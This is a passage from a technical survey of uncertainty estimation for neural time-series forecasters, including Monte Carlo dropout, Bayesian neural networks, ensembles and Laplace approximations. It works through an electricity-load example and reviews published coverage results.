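Huang and Qiu produced this kind of interval for three recent forecasters, iTransformer, Leddam and SOFTS, on 12 datasets of traffic, weather, electricity and similar series. Each model forecast the next 96 steps from the previous 96. The researchers set the dropout rate to 0.3, ran 100 passes, and used the 5% and 95% quantiles of the passes as the limits of a 90% interval. Coverage ranged from 19.0% for iTransformer on one of the electrical-transformer temperature datasets to 59.7% for Leddam on road traffic, and averaged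 about 34% over the 36 combinations of model and dataset. iTransformer's intervals contained 0.4% of outcomes for the worst-covered variable in one traffic dataset.

If the errors were normally distributed, these coverage figures would mean that the intervals were between two and seven times too narrow. On the electricity data, they were about a fifth as wide as the intervals from Huang and Qiu's own method, which covered 89% of outcomes. The experiment doesn't test Gal and Ghahramani's full procedure, because the intervals leave out the noise. It also used the same untuned dropout rate everywhere. The load example would lead one to expect the low coverage, which doesn't show whether the dropout spread was a good or bad estimate of model uncertainty.

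Zhu and Laptev had included a noise term eight years earlier. Their forecaster at Uber predicted the next day's completed trips in eight large North American cities from the previous 28 days. They trained it on three years of data, used the following four months for validation, and tested it on the last eight. They distinguished three sources of error:

- **Model uncertainty** came from the spread under dropout in the layers that make the prediction.
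- **Misspecification** arises when a new input looks unlike the training data. They tried to capture it by also applying dropout in the encoder, a recurrent network that summarises the input window.
- **Inherent noise** came from the mean squared residual on the validation period.

With 5% dropout, the nominal 95% intervals covered an average of 78.2% of observations when dropout was limited to the prediction layers, 90.6% when it extended to the encoder, and 95.2% when the noise was also added. Zhu and Laptev attribute the rise to 90.6% to the encoder's response to unfamiliar inputs. But dropping units in more layers also tends to widen the intervals on ordinary days, and we can't distinguish the two explanations because their table gives coverage without widths. Coverage in individual cities ranged around the 95.2% average, from 90.5% in Chicago to 99.2% in Boston. The standard error for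 one city over eight months of daily forecasts would be about 1.4 percentage points if the days were independent.

Dropout alone came much closer to its target coverage at Uber than in Huang and Qiu's tests. If errors are normal, 78% coverage from a 95% interval implies that the dropout spread was about 63% of the total error, compared with 29% in the load example. Uber's result may be closer because a large city's daily total combines many riders, which leaves relatively little noise.

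Zhu and Laptev's noise estimate counts some of the error twice, because held-out residuals already include the model's mistakes. They show this in their derivation and accept the wider intervals as conservative. In the load example, the residual variance is 436, and adding the dropout variance of 36 again gives an interval of ± 36 MW with 91% coverage. To avoid the double counting, a user can subtract the average dropout variance from the residual variance and use the remainder, here 400, as the noise variance.

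The method was fast enough for Uber to use in production, running a few hundred passes per monitored metric within ten milliseconds. The system raised an alarm when a value fell outside the metric's 95% interval. In a test on 100 metrics, it found all 17 real anomalies, and 81% of its alarms were correct.

Once the user adds noise drawn from held-out residuals, that noise accounts for most of the prediction interval's width. Dropout is then worth the extra computation only if the spread of its predictions grows on inputs where the forecaster is less reliable.

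### Whether the spread behaves like a posterior

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, but Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution doesn't. The reason can be seen in a model with one weight. Suppose heating load equals a weight w times the number of degrees the temperature is below 15°C, the true weight is 5 MW per degree, and the noise is 20 MW. All the training days are 10 degrees below 15°C, so the correct average is 50 MW.

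With a weak prior, the exact posterior for that average has a standard deviation of 20/√N, which is 2 MW after 100 days and 0.2 MW after 10,000. A dropout rate of 10% removes the weight on 10% of passes on average, and squared-error training makes the forecast about 50 MW when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. The forecasts across passes therefore have a mean of 45 MW and a standard deviation of 50 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 15 MW. Apart from random variation in the fitted weight, this standard deviation is the same after 100 days as after 10,000, because it depends only on the dropout rate and the size of the effect.

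In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to training, which fits the weights but leaves the distribution of the masks as the user set it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) likewise notes that the variational method does not fit the dropout rate. Le Folgoc and colleagues also tested a regression with ten weights, whose exact posterior has a formula. Dropout can turn each weight on or off, so its version of the posterior contains only 1,024 possible models. The true model was not among them, so it had a probability of zero.

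That last criticism matters less for prediction intervals than it first appears, because a finite set of forecasts can have the right spread without containing the exact truth, as a finite ensemble can. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, each possible setting has a small normal distribution around it, although they make its width so small that a computer effectively treats it as zero. The failure to narrow is more serious because it directly affects the width of the intervals.

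Defenders of the method reply that the user can tune the rate. In the one-weight example, a developer who chose the rate by likelihood on held-out days would pick a value close to zero once there was plenty of data. Concrete dropout automates the choice by replacing the on-or-off mask with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust each layer's rate along with its weights. Chavare's version adds the following penalty to the training loss, where r with subscript j is the rate of layer j:

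$$\lambda_r \sum_j \big(r_j\log r_j+(1-r_j)\log(1-r_j)\big)$$

The penalty pushes the dropout rates towards 50%, while fitting the data lowers them. For the spread to narrow as data accumulate, the developer must scale the penalty weight λ_r as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. This scaling comes from dividing the variational objective by N. Learning the rates also requires retraining the model.

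A dropout rate chosen for accuracy may be a poor choice for uncertainty. In the study of astronomical spectra, accuracy was clearly highest for rates between 8% and 18%, and the researchers chose 12.5%. However, Zhu and Laptev found their estimates fairly stable over a reasonable range of rates, and Gal and Ghahramani found almost no difference between 10% and 20% in one network after training had converged. A large network can spread an effect over more units when the rate is higher, which the one-weight model cannot do.

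Even a well-chosen dropout rate sets only the overall size of the spread of the predictions. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether the spread widens where data are missing. They fitted small networks with 15% dropout to samples from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the training range. Uncertainty increased inside the gap for both a Gaussian process (a statistical model that defines a distribution over possible curves) and a Bayesian neural network, but the dropout spread stayed roughly constant across the whole range. It also stayed roughly constant in a two-dimensional version, despite large errors in the region without data.

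Gal and Ghahramani had reported a more encouraging result on atmospheric carbon dioxide. None of their models continued the seasonal cycle beyond the training period, but the dropout spread of a network with rectified linear units, whose outputs can grow without limit, increased as the forecasts moved further from the data. The spread stayed bounded in a network with tanh units, which level off. In the variance formula above, dropout variance grows with the size of the hidden contributions, which may explain the difference. These contributions needn't be larger in a gap between observations, so a heatwave that pushes the temperature far above its training range might widen the load intervals, while an unfamiliar combination of ordinary temperatures and holidays might not.

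Djupskås and colleagues got a better pattern of uncertainty by combining the passes of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks differed most where data were scarce, so the combined spread widened there. The spread looked even more like the Bayesian results when they trained the networks without dropout. This improvement requires training several networks, which removes the main advantage of Monte Carlo dropout.

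### Comparisons with ensembles in 2026

Two studies from 2026 compared ensembles of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout and reached different conclusions.

In Chavare's crash simulations, bands of two standard deviations should have covered about 95% of outcomes. Dropout with learned rates covered 100%, while the ensemble covered only 42%. Nine of the ten ensemble members agreed closely but shared the same error, so the spread of their predictions could not reveal it. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.9% against 4.5% for the dropout network, and its bands were a little over half as wide as the dropout network's. A load forecaster can infer little about coverage from these results, because the outcomes came from a physics simulator with essentially no noise. The test also included only five simulated crashes, each tracked at one point on the bumper.

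*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) used two real series, monthly US electricity production and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The recurrent networks forecast five steps ahead and returned a variance as well as a mean, so every method's uncertainty estimates included noise in the data. Dropout's point forecasts were no more accurate than a single network's on either series, and the ensemble's were more accurate than both. On electricity, dropout had the worst likelihood of the four methods tested, although its calibration was similar to the ensemble's. On temperature, it had a better likelihood than the single network but about the same calibration. Dropout was also worse than the ensemble at identifying which forecasts would have large errors. This comparison is more relevant to forecasting, but the electricity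 series has only 397 observations, which leaves about 79 months for testing.

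## Retraining the same architecture: Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

A developer who can retrain the model but must keep its layers can measure model uncertainty with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over the weights, or with an ensemble of retrained copies. Both usually need more training or memory than Monte Carlo dropout, and they still require an estimate of the noise in the data.

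### From a prior to a predictive distribution

The Bayesian calculation starts from the prior p(θ) over the weights θ. Developers usually choose an independent normal distribution with mean zero for every weight. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed outcomes under a given setting. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and independent across N training examples, the likelihood of the data D is

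$$p(D\mid\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal N\big(y_i;\,f_\theta(x_i),\,\sigma^2\big)$$

where f with subscript θ is the network's forecast. The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a term that does not depend on the weights. A squared-error forecaster therefore fits the framework without a new output, because σ is a single number that the developer can estimate outside the network.

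Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior. Averaging over the posterior then gives the predictive distribution of a new outcome:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'},\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

In the load example, forecasts made with weights drawn from the posterior would have a standard deviation of 6 MW. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 20 MW to each forecast gives the predictive distribution, which has a standard deviation of 20.9 MW.

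These integrals have one dimension for every weight. The small recurrent network that Blørstad and colleagues used has 5,538 parameters, so trying every combination of ten values per parameter would take 10⁵⁵³⁸ runs. The posterior also has many separate peaks, partly because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the forecast. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior or draw samples from it.

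When training windows start every hour and the forecast horizon is 24 hours, almost every outcome enters the likelihood 24 times. The product above treats the errors on these repeated outcomes as independent, although they are correlated. The posterior is therefore too narrow, as if the load record were much longer than it is.

### A mean and a variance for each weight

Blundell and colleagues (2015) approximated the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight, in a method called Bayes by Backprop. Weight j has a mean m and a standard deviation s, both with subscript j. The approximation is "mean-field", meaning that it treats the weights as independent of one another. Each training step works as follows:

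1. For each weight, draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and set the weight to m + sε.
2. Run a batch of training windows through the network with these weights and compute the squared errors.
3. Add a penalty for the difference between the weights' distributions and the prior.
4. Adjust every m and s to reduce the total.

Writing each random weight as m + sε lets ordinary backpropagation compute how the loss depends on m and s. The objective has the same form as the one behind Monte Carlo dropout. With a prior standard deviation of s₀ and a fixed noise level, it is

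$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_q\Big[\sum_{i}\big(y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2\Big]+\sum_j\Big[\log\frac{s_0}{s_j}+\frac{s_j^2+m_j^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12\Big]$$

where q is the fitted distribution of the weights. The first term narrows the distribution of any weight that strongly affects the forecast. The second pulls every weight towards the prior, so a weight with little influence keeps roughly its prior spread.

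To forecast, the user draws a full set of weights many times, runs the input through the network once per draw, and adds σ² to the variance of the outputs. The network needs about twice the memory of an ordinary one. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (Toure, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.63 million stored parameters for 17 Bayes by Backprop encoders (networks that turn a time-series window into hidden values), compared with 4.82 million for ordinary encoders.

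Treating the weights as independent can make the intervals slightly too wide on ordinary inputs and far too narrow on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the load forecaster reads two nearby weather stations, each with its own weight. Their temperatures nearly always agree, so the training data determine the sum of the two weights well but not how to divide it. Let each weight have a posterior standard deviation of 1 MW per degree, with a correlation of −0.99 between them. When both stations are 10 degrees below 15°C, which is an ordinary input, the correct model uncertainty is 1.4 MW and the best mean-field approximation gives 2.0 MW. If one station is 10 degrees below and the other is at 15°C, the input is unfamiliar and the correct value is 10 MW, but the approximation gives 1.4 MW.

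### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights from the posterior itself, without assuming they are normal or independent. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ). The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. The acceptance rule corrects for errors in the simulated motion, so that over a long run the samples follow the posterior.

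The standard algorithm computes a gradient over the whole training record at every small step. A run of 100 draws with 1,000 steps each needs 100,000 passes through the data. If ordinary training takes 50 passes and one hour, this would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran the method on modern networks as a benchmark for approximations that need less computation, and most forecasters can realistically use it only for that purpose too.

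### Variational training at close to ordinary cost

Improved Variational Online Newton, or IVON, fits a mean-field distribution inside the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. It keeps a running estimate h of the loss's curvature for each weight, which measures how sharply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its best value. The standard deviation of weight j is then

$$s_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h_j+\delta)}}$$

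where λ is the effective number of training examples and δ is the weight decay. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) notes that IVON requires no change to the architecture or the training objective, which makes it a natural candidate when the layers are fixed.

The reported training overhead is small. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports about 1% over Adam, the most common optimiser, and *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) describes the computational demands as nearly identical to those of AdamW, an Adam variant. Forecasting still takes several passes, because each pass uses weights sampled from the fitted distribution, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes.

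*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), which introduced IVON, tested it on TinyImageNet, an image-classification dataset. IVON's accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 59.4% for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 50.7% for AdamW. Its calibration error was 0.049, compared with 0.176 for SGD and 0.357 for AdamW. According to the paper, good results are often very easy to obtain, although the audio study found that some settings need careful tuning. None of these tests involved forecasting, so while IVON is promising, a developer should check its coverage on held-out load data.

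### Priors, underfitting and cold posteriors

It is hard to tell how wide a range of forecasts, in megawatts, a prior over weights implies. Suppose the last layer of the load forecaster takes a weighted sum of 256 hidden values, each about 1 in size, and every weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. Before training, the forecasts have a standard deviation of √256 = 16 scaled units, or 1,600 MW if one unit is 100 MW. With four times as many hidden values, the same prior would give a standard deviation of 3,200 MW. A developer can check a prior by drawing weights from it, running a few weeks of inputs through the network, and seeing whether the forecasts are at all plausible.

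Mean-field training can also underfit. The penalty has one term per weight, so in a large network with little data it can outweigh the squared errors. Many weights then stay close to the prior, and the point forecasts get worse.

Wenzel and colleagues (2020) drew attention to a more puzzling problem: Bayesian networks often predict better when their posterior is narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the adjusted posterior with a temperature T:

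$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

The ordinary posterior has T = 1, and a "cold" posterior has a lower temperature. If the posterior is normal, its variance is proportional to T, so a temperature of 0.25 halves the model uncertainty. On an ordinary evening, this reduces the load forecaster's model uncertainty from 6 to 3 MW, but the total uncertainty only from 20.9 to 20.2 MW. In the heatwave, where model uncertainty was 30 MW, the 90% interval shrinks from ± 59 to ± 41 MW. A temperature chosen for accuracy on ordinary days could therefore make the intervals too narrow on exceptional ones.

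If the prior and likelihood were correct and the calculation exact, cooling should not help. Researchers disagree about which of these conditions fails:

- **Likelihood.** Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the effect in their experiments to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Nabarro and colleagues (2022) found that it could persist even when they gave augmentation a proper Bayesian treatment.
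- **Prior.** Fortuin and colleagues (2022) found that priors better suited to the architecture changed the strength of the effect. Cheng and colleagues compared four families of prior on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth, and found that the choice made little difference.
- **Approximation.** The inference method mattered much more in the same experiments, and mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold-posterior effect. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Odgers and colleagues (2026) in which mean-field inference overestimated the predictive variance and cooling compensated for it. The weather-station example produces the same overestimate on ordinary inputs.

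*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) links these explanations by showing that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the effect only when the posterior underfits. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so tuning the temperature is more defensible than it first appears. The amount of data may also matter. In *Priors Matter* (2025), lower temperatures clearly improved agents learning to play simple games, but the paper cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample.

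Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on simple priors. For prediction intervals, the developer should tune for the Winkler score or CRPS rather than for point accuracy, and include volatile periods in the validation data.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) proposed a simpler procedure. The developer trains the same architecture M times, with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples each time. The copies settle on different weights and tend to disagree more where the data constrain them less. If copy m forecasts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², both with subscript m, an equal mixture of the copies has

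$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m,\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

If five copies of the load forecaster gave the same five forecasts as the earlier dropout passes, each with a noise standard deviation of 20 MW, the total variance would again be 400 + 36 = 436 MW².

In the original method, each network predicts its own noise variance through a second output. A network with one output per time step and squared-error training can't do this, so only the variance of 36 remains and the interval is again ± 10 MW. The developer can instead estimate the noise variance from the averaged forecast's residuals on held-out data and add it, taking the same precaution against double counting as for dropout.

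The compute and memory an ensemble needs grow in proportion to M, the number of copies, although the copies can run in parallel. Chavare trained the ten crash-simulation networks in about ten hours on a fast graphics processor, and the dropout network in 2.6 hours on a slower one.

A small ensemble gives an imprecise estimate of the spread between forecasts. For roughly normal forecasts, the relative standard error of the standard deviation is about 35% with five copies and 24% with ten. On an ordinary evening, a 35% error in the 6 MW spread would change the load forecaster's interval only slightly, to between ± 33 and ± 35 MW. In the heatwave, the same relative error would put it anywhere from ± 46 to ± 74 MW. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no appreciable improvement beyond ten networks, so five to ten is a reasonable starting point.

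One badly trained copy can also dominate the spread. Nine of Chavare's ten networks had errors of about 2.5%, and the tenth had 6.7%. In three of the five test crashes, the tenth network widened the bands to 10–11 mm, and they covered 65% to 67% of time steps. In the other two, the bands were 2–4 mm wide and covered only 5% or 6%. Most of the coverage came from a training failure, which is not a dependable basis for uncertainty estimates.

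### Cheaper ensembles that still need training

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) starts from a trained network and continues training with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. The developer records the weights at regular intervals, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws new sets of weights from it when forecasting. If the original training took 50 passes through the data, ten more would add 20% to the training time, while training four extra copies of the network would add 400%. Batch normalisation layers need new averages for each draw, which means running training inputs through the network again.

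Snapshot ensembling raises and lowers the learning rate several times during one training run and saves the weights at the end of each cycle. Five cycles of ten passes through the training data produce five networks in a single fifty-pass run, but these networks share much of their training history and may disagree less than independently trained ones. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that includes snapshot ensembles, deep ensembles and variational networks.

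BatchEnsemble trains its members together and makes them share most of their weights. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and member k has two short vectors, r for the inputs and s for the outputs. Its effective weights are

$$W^{(k)}_{ij}=W_{ij}\,r^{(k)}_i\,s^{(k)}_j$$

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each ensemble member adds only 512 numbers plus its own biases. The extra vectors change the layers during training, but the developer can later multiply them into the shared weights and export each member as an ordinary network with the original architecture. This could satisfy a system that only accepts that architecture.

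| Method | Training | Stored numbers | Passes per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | One run | About twice the weights | One per draw |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many passes through the data per draw | One set of weights per draw | One per draw |
| Deep ensemble | M runs | M sets of weights | M |
| SWAG | Extra training after one run | At least twice the weights | One per draw |
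| Snapshot ensemble | One run with M cycles | M sets of weights | M |
| BatchEnsemble | One run with M members | One set plus short vectors | M, in one batch |

### Whether ensembles are approximately Bayesian

Chavare calls deep ensembles non-Bayesian, and Besher and colleagues classify them separately from Bayesian models. Cheng and colleagues instead count them as a simple form of Bayesian inference in which a finite set of networks represents the posterior.

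The argument against reading an ensemble as Bayesian is that nothing in the training makes the copies follow the posterior. In the one-weight heating model from the discussion of dropout, the squared error has a single minimum, so training gives every copy the same weight and the ensemble's spread is zero. Yet the posterior standard deviation of the average load is still 2 MW after 100 days. If the developer added fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 20 MW to the outcomes before training each copy, the fitted averages would vary by the correct 2 MW. An ordinary ensemble is trained without this noise, so its spread depends on the loss having several minima.

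Repulsive ensembles try to close this gap. In the version Cheng and colleagues describe, each update moves a network's weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(\theta\mid D)-\nabla_\theta\log\rho(\theta)$$

where ρ is the density of the ensemble's members. The first part pulls each network towards probable weights, and the second pushes it away from the others. Very different weights can produce the same forecasts, so some versions push the forecasts apart instead.

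Defenders of the Bayesian reading, such as Wilson and Izmailov (2020), judge a method by how well it approximates the predictive integral. A few copies of a network in different minima can represent more of the plausible functions than many draws around one minimum, which may give almost identical forecasts. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles' predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than mean-field predictions were, although they still differed from the Monte Carlo predictions. This result supports ensembles as a useful approximation but does not show that their spread reliably measures posterior width.

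How much of the spread belongs in the interval depends on why the forecasts differ. If forecasts from five copies of the network differ only because of independent training errors of 6 MW, averaging them reduces the error to 2.7 MW, so including the full 6 MW in the interval overstates the error. The full amount is appropriate if each copy represents a different plausible relationship between weather and load. Neither calculation includes errors that all the copies share, so the developer still has to measure the interval's coverage on held-out data.

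### Results on time series

Toure and colleagues compared these methods on seven datasets, including weather, electricity consumption, transformer temperatures and industrial vibration. All the networks returned both a forecast and a standard deviation, so the intervals included noise. Bayes by Backprop had the worst average squared error, 0.443, against 0.396 for five-member ensembles and 0.389 for Monte Carlo dropout. The higher error is consistent with underfitting. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method treats the weights, because the pretrained encoders were also selected separately for each method.

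Toure and colleagues obtained a lower error, 0.390, by building each Bayesian weight matrix from two thinner ones, which took 82% fewer parameters than Bayes by Backprop. The layers keep their input and output sizes, but the factorisation limits which weight matrices they can represent. The factorised version's 90% intervals covered 89.0% of outcomes when the researchers chose the encoders whose uncertainty grew least on the new data, and 82.3% when they chose those pretrained on the most similar datasets.

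In the comparison by Blørstad and colleagues on monthly electricity production and daily temperatures, BatchEnsemble had the best point forecasts and the best likelihood on both series. The ten-member version had 10,790 parameters, about a fifth of the deep ensemble's 55,380. For calibration, BatchEnsemble did best on one of two measures for electricity and tied with a single network on the other, but the deep ensemble did best on temperature.

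Weight sharing has worked less well on images. In Lafage and colleagues' tests on street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 64.9% for four-member BatchEnsembles, 71.6% for a single network and 74.9% for a deep ensemble. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers, which reuse weights across an image, make it harder for the members to differ. A forecasting model with convolutional layers may have the same problem.

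Blørstad and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar inputs by removing extreme values from the training data for California house prices. The deep ensemble's typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while a single network's rose to 0.54. The ensemble's average predictive variance reached 0.417, a standard deviation of 0.65. Its uncertainty increased, as it should on unfamiliar inputs, but to more than three times the typical error. A few extreme cases could account for much of the average variance.

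*A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) predicts how soil responds to a sequence of loads. Pooling networks raised the coverage of its 95% intervals on all four datasets. On one dataset, single networks had a median coverage of 51%, ranging from 1% to 98% across five retrained configurations, while the pooled ensemble covered 96%. On the other three, pooling raised coverage from 67% to 95%, from 53% to 87%, and from 94% to 100%. Retraining several times also shows how much the result of a single run depends on chance.

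### What a changed output layer would add

If only the layers before the output are fixed, the developer can replace the final layer and train it to predict quantiles. Huang and Qiu did this with iTransformer, Leddam and SOFTS, adding two linear layers that predict the 5% and 95% quantiles and training the networks on pinball loss. Across the same 12 datasets as their dropout test, coverage averaged about 84% against a 90% target, ranging from 75.9% to 90.4%. The dropout intervals, which left out the noise, had an average coverage of about 34%.

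Only one of the 36 combinations of model and dataset reached 90% coverage. If errors were normally distributed, coverage of 84% would mean the intervals were about 14% too narrow, and 75.9% would mean they were about 29% too narrow. Coverage was also sometimes much lower for individual variables or forecast steps than on average. iTransformer's intervals covered 87.5% of outcomes in one traffic dataset but only 6.5% for the worst-covered variable, and SOFTS's covered 88.5% of solar-power outcomes but only 72.2% at the worst forecast step. Huang and Qiu attribute the shortfalls to changes between the training and test periods. Even a developer who can change the output layer would therefore need recent held-out outcomes to correct the quantiles.

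## Adding model uncertainty to trained weights

A user who can read a frozen forecaster's weights and hidden values can estimate its model uncertainty without retraining it. The Laplace approximation estimates how much the weights could change before the model fit the training data clearly worse. Other methods measure how far a new input's hidden values are from those of past inputs. As with dropout and ensembles, the user still has to account for noise in the data separately.

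### The Laplace approximation

MacKay introduced this approximation for neural networks in the early 1990s, as *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) recounts. It starts from the posterior's negative logarithm. With noise variance σ² and a normal prior on the weights with precision δ (variance 1/δ), this is, apart from a constant,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

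If training has reached a minimum at the weights θ̂, the slope there is zero, and the loss nearby is approximately quadratic:

$$L(\theta)\approx L(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L and describes its curvature. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), so approximating L with a quadratic around the trained weights gives a normal distribution centred at those weights, with the inverse of H as its covariance. The variance of this approximate posterior is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where it is flat.

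At weights that are not an exact minimum, H can have negative curvature in some directions, which would mean a negative variance. Most software therefore replaces it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which for a network with one output is

$$G=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i)\,J(x_i)^{\top}+\delta I$$

where J(x) is the gradient of the forecast with respect to the weights and I is the identity matrix. No outcomes appear in this formula. A user who knows the noise variance needs only the training inputs.

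### Four ways to store the curvature

The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion numbers. The Kronecker-factored version, which Ritter and colleagues (2018) applied to Laplace approximations, ignores the links between weights in different layers. Within each layer, it combines a small matrix computed from the layer's inputs with another computed from the gradients at its outputs. The diagonal version keeps one variance per weight. The last-layer version treats all earlier weights as exact and keeps the full matrix for the final layer only.

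The storage figures below assume a million weights in layers 256 units wide, with four bytes per number. Bergna and colleagues measured the times on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Without any uncertainty method, that network took 1.2 seconds to run on the test set.

| Version | What it keeps | Storage | Fitting time | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every pair of weights | 4 TB | Not measured | Not measured |
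| Kronecker-factored | Two small matrices per layer | 8 MB | 130 s | 2.9 s |
| Diagonal | One variance per weight | 4 MB | 2,340 s | 2.4 s |
| Last layer | Every pair of weights feeding one output | 0.3 MB | 42 s | 4.6 s |

The diagonal version's long fitting time probably reflects the software more than the method. On a deeper image network, the diagonal version took 40 seconds and the last-layer version took 4,980 seconds, so published times are a poor guide to how long fitting will take on another model.

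In the earlier example with two weather stations, a diagonal approximation, which drops correlations, gives a model uncertainty of 1.4 MW on the unfamiliar input instead of the correct 10 MW. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) found diagonal versions significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones on image classification. For networks that were already trained, applying the approximation to the last layer alone typically worked better than applying it to all layers, because it underfitted less. Its computational requirements were almost the same as the plain network's, while those of ensembles and variational networks were two to five times as high. Daxberger and colleagues therefore made a Kronecker-factored last layer the default in their software library.

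### Sampling the weights or linearising the network

The user can turn uncertain weights into uncertain forecasts in two ways, both available in *laplax* (2025), a library for the JAX framework. One is to draw many sets of weights from the normal distribution and run the network once with each. The other is to replace the network, for small changes in its weights, with a straight-line approximation:

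$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\hat\theta}(x)+J(x)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\approx J(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,J(x)+\sigma^2$$

Σ is the covariance of the weights. Linearising needs no sampling and leaves the point forecast at exactly 500 MW. So for a forecaster trained on squared error, the earlier warning that Laplace methods can change the point forecast applies only to sampling.

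Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, show how sampling can fail. They fitted a small network to the sum of two sine waves plus noise and let the weights vary only along the directions with the greatest curvature. They then added flatter directions until 90% intervals covered 90% of held-out points. With 1,000 training points this took 43 directions, and sampling along them degraded both the mean forecast and the intervals. The variance along flat directions is large, so the samples probably left the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Linearising restored the mean, but nominal 95% intervals covered only about 40% of points even with 50 directions, compared with about 75% when there were 100 training points.

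Low coverage should be expected here, because the intervals left out the noise and a correct posterior narrows as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney divide the data term of the loss by the number of training examples, so that the variance stops shrinking. Two directions were then enough for 90% coverage on the sine waves, and three were enough on a dataset of concrete strengths, where the standard posterior reached only about 60% with 50 directions. But they chose the number of directions on the same held-out cases whose coverage they report, and the inflated model uncertainty makes up for the missing noise. For prediction intervals, it is simpler to keep the standard posterior and add the noise variance σ².

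### The last-layer variance

Most forecasters end in a linear layer, which multiplies the last hidden values φ(x), or features, by weights w and adds them up. The gradient of the forecast with respect to w is then φ(x) itself, so the straight-line approximation is exact. If each row of the matrix Φ holds the features of one training input, the weights' covariance and the variance of a new outcome are

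$$\Sigma=\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\delta I\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\varphi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\varphi(x)+\sigma^2$$

This is Bayesian linear regression on the features, as *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) points out. It is exact only for the last layer, when the noise is normal, and does not account for uncertainty in the features.

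Suppose the load forecaster has a single feature. The noise variance is 400, the squared feature values in the training data sum to 1,000, and the prior precision is 0.1. The weight's precision is then 1,000/400 + 0.1 = 2.6, so its variance is 1/2.6 = 0.385 and its standard deviation is 0.62. On an ordinary evening with a feature value of 2, uncertainty in the weight gives the forecast a standard deviation of 2 × 0.62 = 1.2 MW. At a feature value of 20, far from the training data, the standard deviation is 12.4 MW. Adding the noise variance gives 90% intervals of ±33 MW and ±39 MW.

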